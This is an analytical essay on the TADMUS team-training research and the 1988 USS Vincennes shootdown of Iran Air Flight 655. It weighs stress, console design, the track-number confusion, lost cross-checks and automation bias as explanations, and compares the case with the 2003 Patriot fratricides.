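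The positive and negative scores are also less striking than they sound, because standardized scores average zero across the whole sample. If two groups of equal size are standardized together, a positive average in one means an equally negative average in the other. The signs therefore show that the teams with both aids did better than the controls relative to their workload, but not that either group did well.

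### Twenty-eight soldiers and an autonomous aid

Mullins and Fiore used the same measure in an Army simulation with 28 soldiers in two teams of 14. Some soldiers drove vehicles, including robotic ones, while others fired on enemy forces or commanded a squad. Each team completed ten missions over five days. In half the missions, the soldiers had an autonomous aid that suggested when to switch tasks or call a preset maneuver and let them reassign tasks among themselves. The researchers measured performance by how quickly the team finished the mission.

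Efficiency was higher with the aid, by about half a standard deviation overall, but one team gained much more than the other. Its score rose from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team's rose from −0.27 to −0.07. Members of the team that gained more had known each other less well beforehand, and Mullins and Fiore suggested that the aid made up for this. It may have, but with only two teams, it is impossible to tell whether this or some other difference between them mattered.

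The study had 28 soldiers and ten missions but only 20 separate measurements of performance, because everyone in a team shared the same mission time. The statistical model allowed for repeated answers from the same soldier but not for these shared times, so the result probably looks more certain than it is. Commanders benefited less than drivers and gunners, but there were only four commanders. The study shows that the measure can be useful outside a ship's CIC, but it is not evidence that the TADMUS training works, because these soldiers did not receive it.

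### Did the fleet use it?

The program's own papers describe steps toward regular use of the training, but they don't support the claim by the Office of Naval Research, which sponsored TADMUS, that the program revolutionized the Navy's team training. According to Johnston and colleagues, a separate, more advanced research program refined team dimensional training for instructors aboard ships. McCarthy and colleagues were combining the lessons on stress, teamwork and decisions into a single computer course for schools and ships, partly because budgets and crews were shrinking. Both groups had helped develop the training, and in these papers neither group reported how many crews received it or whether those crews performed better at sea.

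There is less evidence that the displays were adopted. Johnston and colleagues reported that parts of the DSS were being used in research on the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a new console meant to let a smaller team handle air defense. That project also used the program's scenarios, rating methods and rater training. At that stage, researchers were comparing full-sized teams with smaller ones in a demonstration, and the project was not equipping ships.

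## Was stress the right explanation, and what does the case show about automation?

The Navy set up TADMUS on the assumption that stress had impaired the Vincennes crew's judgment. The evidence for this was weak from the start, and others blamed the consoles, the organization of the combat information center or the captain. These explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies.

### What the behavioral scientists told Congress

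The congressional hearing on human factors mainly addressed whether the shootdown involved behavior that scientists understood poorly, and what they knew about rapid, complex decisions under high stress. Four behavioral scientists testified. *Judgment and decision making under stress*, by Kowalski-Trakofler, Vaught and Scharf, summarizes their answers. The four agreed that researchers had not studied the subject adequately and knew little about severe stress in groups. They also believed that stress narrows attention and makes judgment worse, although they could cite no data for the effect on judgment.

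Much of what happened aboard the Vincennes fits their description. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the petty officer who reported the descent was yelling by the end. The ship's tapes recorded the anti-air warfare coordinator pressing the wrong button at least five times when the system prompted him to select a weapon, but he was new to the job, so inexperience could explain his errors as much as stress.

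The psychologist Kenneth Hammond disputed the claim that little was known about decisions under stress, arguing that there was already substantial research on them. Kowalski-Trakofler and her co-authors at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) replied that this depends on what counts as stress. A loud noise or a tight deadline in a laboratory may affect people very differently from knowing that someone could die, and researchers cannot ethically create that kind of danger.

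The NIOSH researchers also thought the scientists' other two conclusions were too simple. They describe an experiment by Dorner and Pfeifer in which 40 people fought simulated forest fires for five hours, half of them while hearing a disturbing noise. The two groups did equally well overall, but the stressed group made fewer mistakes in setting priorities, while the other group controlled its firefighting operations better. Narrower attention can therefore help if it leads people to ignore unimportant details.

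Other experiments were less reassuring. Keinan and colleagues found that people under stress offered solutions before considering all the alternatives. Kerstholt asked people to keep a simulated athlete from collapsing and found that they tended to wait for more information while the athlete's condition got worse, which led to significantly more collapses under high time pressure.

Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues at NIOSH are somewhat inconsistent, because they doubt that laboratory results apply to real emergencies when they answer Hammond but rely on such results to challenge the scientists. Their more modest conclusion, that stress affects decisions but nobody knows exactly how, holds up better. They recount one of Hammond's examples, in which the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf in 1988. The captain worked out that his ship would sink before the crew could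 put out the fire, so he went against Navy protocol and dealt with the flooding first. This one case shows that a captain can reason well in mortal danger, though not that stress is harmless.

The Vincennes crew also had reasons unrelated to stress to expect an F-14. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Iranian F-14s had flown patrols from Bandar Abbas at about 10:30 on each of the two previous mornings. Flight 655 took off at 10:17. A calm crew might have made the same first guess but should have had a better chance of correcting it.

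The idea that stress contributed to the shootdown was tentative when it entered the research literature. A National Academies Press volume cites it as a 1992 conjecture by Wickens.

### The track number that changed hands

Aegis gave the crew accurate data, but mistakes were easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude and the IFF range gate had to be moved by hand. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into giving officers the option to display altitude there and making the gate follow the selected track.

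The screens help explain why nobody corrected the altitude error, but not how it began, because the petty officer who reported the descent had a correct readout. One possible source of the error is the change in the airliner's track number during the flight.

The Vincennes first labelled Flight 655 as track 4474, while the Sides, which was following the same aircraft, labelled it 4131. The two ships shared tracks over a data link, and within about a minute the Vincennes's system had matched the tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

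Anyone who remembered the old number could then have entered it and read out the altitude and speed of the wrong aircraft. The figures would have been correct for that aircraft, but listeners would have applied them to the one approaching the ship. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, presents this as what happened. Cox writes that Rogers asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of a US Navy jet returning to a carrier.

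Fogarty's report does not support so definite an account. He concluded that no track crossover had occurred, but his reason was that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131. That doesn't rule out someone using the old number, and the tapes show that one operator on the Vincennes did select the new track 4474 for five seconds. The speeds in the report also fit the theory surprisingly well:

| Aircraft | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) |
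|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 at missile launch, from the tapes | 385 | 12,950 |
| New track 4474 when the operator selected it | 448 | Over 11,000 |
| The approaching aircraft, as two operators remembered it | 445 and 450 | 7,800 |

Fogarty attributed another crewman's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner passing through that altitude as it fell after the missiles hit. This might explain the altitude in the last row, but it doesn't obviously explain the speed.

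The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. Track 4474 disappeared from the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, while the airliner was still more than 15 miles away. Rogers received the first false altitude report after that, and the petty officer who made it remembered noticing the change to 4131. A mix-up might explain why two other operators remembered a descent at 20 to 25 miles, and their belief could then have spread. But this is an inference that cannot be checked against the tapes, which did not record which tracks Rogers, the TAO and the air-defense officer beside Rogers selected on their own consoles.

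### Too few independent checks

Rogers believed that the crew had confused two aircraft, and an early study supported this view. For her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) interviewed Rogers and used regression and correlation to compare the crew's recollections with the ship's data. She concluded that the main problem was a failure to tell the two aircraft apart. She attributed it to a lack of negative feedback, meaning information that makes a system correct itself, as a high temperature reading makes a thermostat turn off the heat. She considered stress less important than the Navy had first thought.

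Her statistics could show that the crew's memories did not match Flight 655, but they could not show that anyone was looking at a different aircraft. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation involving a confusing track number. But Dotterway's point about feedback holds even if there was no second aircraft, because the Vincennes's CIC had lost some of its usual checks.

Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had transferred direction of its air defense from the anti-air warfare coordinator to a more experienced officer, who sat beside him. This officer also had to report on the air and surface battles by radio to the task force commander, and Fogarty thought the extra work made it harder for the officer to judge the aircraft independently. An inexperienced officer who had qualified through on-the-job training became the coordinator. Crist believed that this removed a double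 check on the operators' reports, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it. Drawing on the medical team's analysis, Fogarty said that the petty officer who reported the descent saw the new coordinator as weak and took the lead himself.

The internal voice circuit was another weak point. Many stations had joined it, and its quality became so poor that the crew had to switch to another circuit during the engagement. The operators knew the procedure for calling a specific person but did not always use it.

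Just before authorizing the missiles, Rogers asked again whether the IFF code was military, and his crew said it was, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's August 1993 article *Vincennes case study*, which cites Rogers's own book. The answer came from the same people and rested on the same mistaken belief, so it made him more confident without giving him any new evidence.

TADMUS's team training dealt with some of these problems, especially poor communication. But a well-coordinated team still needs someone whose job is to compare important reports with the original data. After the accident, Crowe similarly recommended that a senior air-defense officer confirm reports of events such as a descent, particularly when they arrive just as the captain is about to fire.

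### The captain's conduct and the view from the Sides

Some of Rogers's critics thought he should never have been in a gunfight when the airliner took off. The most prominent was David Carlson, the captain of the Sides. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that Rogers had been too aggressive since his first patrol, a month earlier, when the Vincennes came too close to an Iranian frigate that was legally searching a merchant ship. The Sides's crew nicknamed the Vincennes "Robocruiser".

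On 3 July, the Vincennes's helicopter went within two or three miles of the Iranian boats, although its pilot had orders to stay at least four miles away. The boats then fired in its direction. Rogers headed toward them at high speed and entered Iranian waters. The data showed that the boats turned toward him only after he received permission to shoot. Cox adds that the admiral who gave permission did not know the ship was in Iranian waters. By contrast, Fogarty accepted that the boats had been closing on the two American ships and that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly.

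The critics make a strong case about how the crew became overloaded. Without the gunfight, Rogers would have had more time to look at the aircraft and less reason to think it was part of an attack. But his aggressiveness does not explain why a petty officer reported a climbing aircraft as descending. Carlson's account may also be biased, because he disapproved of Rogers before the shootdown. If Carlson was right, the Navy needed to supervise its captains more closely, which neither a new display nor team training would do.

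Carlson had much the same data on the aircraft as Rogers, because the Sides received the Vincennes's tracks over the data link. He judged the aircraft no threat partly because it was slow, climbing and well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. Cox writes that Carlson assessed it as a civilian airliner, but by Carlson's own account he still had the F-14 label in mind and learned only after the launch that his men had recognized a commercial code. Two of them said they had reported this to the Sides's TAO, but he did not remember hearing it.

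Carlson was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would fire at 20 miles, but did not object. "He must know something I don't know," he thought, because the Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team. He later accepted some responsibility for staying silent. On the Sides, as on the Vincennes, useful information did not reach the person who needed it.

### Would the correct altitude have changed the decision?

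TADMUS's displays could have prevented the shootdown only if better information would have changed Rogers's decision. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

The sequence of events partly supports both Crowe and Crist. Rogers sought approval to fire at 20 miles while the altitudes reaching him were still correct, so he was already treating the aircraft as a likely threat, as Crowe's view suggests. But when it reached 20 miles, he held his fire because the ship had not picked up radar signals that would confirm an F-14. He decided to fire only after hearing reports that it was descending, 20 to 30 seconds after the first one, which supports Crist.

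However, the aircraft was also getting closer. It had come within the 13-mile range of a Maverick missile and was nearing 10 miles, where the ship's own missiles started to become less effective. Two new reasons to fire had therefore arisen at almost the same time. Rogers testified that altitude was only one of many pieces of information. Crowe noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack the ship.

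If Crist was right, the DSS targeted the right problem. Rogers had less than half a minute to catch the error, so he needed to see at a glance that the aircraft was climbing. Training could also have helped if it had taught the officer beside him to check a sudden change before passing it on.

If Crowe was right, Rogers also needed a better way to find out what the aircraft was. Fogarty's findings suggest several places to start:

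- US ships in the Gulf had only one VHF radio, tuned to the civil distress frequency. Changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour, so a crew could not easily listen to a pilot talking to air traffic control.
- The ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing.
- The crew had an airline schedule and checked it, but did not find the flight. Cox blames the dark CIC, a time-zone difference and the airliner's late departure.

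Crews' experience with radio warnings may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. A crew could easily have assumed that any aircraft worth challenging was military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

There is not enough evidence to decide between Crist and Crowe. Rogers's hesitation at 20 miles is the best reason to think a correct altitude might have mattered. But the Navy would have taken a risk by relying on better displays alone, because Rogers had several other reasons to fire.

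### Was it automation bias?

Most of the evidence is against treating the Vincennes shootdown as a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although writers on automation often use it as an example. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, and Crowe stressed that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The "unknown-assumed enemy" label followed a standing order that covered every aircraft coming from Iran, and the F-14 label came from the crew. The senior officers relied on their colleagues' reports instead of the computer's data.

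The identification supervisor's mistake comes closer to misplaced trust in automation, since he took a code on his indicator to be the airliner's. But he had to move the indicator's range gate himself, and Fogarty proposed more automation as the remedy.

Faith in Aegis did affect people outside the Vincennes. It was part of the reason Carlson kept quiet, and Fogarty listed confidence in the system among the task force commander's reasons for approving Rogers's plan. Carlson and the commander weren't following a wrong recommendation from a computer, but they assumed that the crew of a better-equipped ship must understand the situation better. In fact, Rogers was relying on mistaken reports from his crew.

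The mistaken reports soon reached Washington. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and flying at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. This closely matches the Vincennes's report after the shootdown, which gave a descent through 7,800 feet at 445 knots (512 miles per hour).

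When Fogarty's findings leaked, the blame shifted to the crew. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. The headline separates men from machines too sharply, because the consoles made it easier to misread the data and harder to notice the mistake.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are better examples of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had wrongly classified the jet as a missile that homes on radar, and the battery's crew accepted the classification and fired. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

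The Patriot crews needed to be more skeptical of their system's output. The same skepticism could have done harm aboard the Vincennes, where the computer had the right altitude and the officers needed to look at it.

Aegis crews can still misidentify aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Such an accident resembles the Vincennes case if the crew overlooked correct data, and the Patriot cases if the crew trusted a wrong classification.
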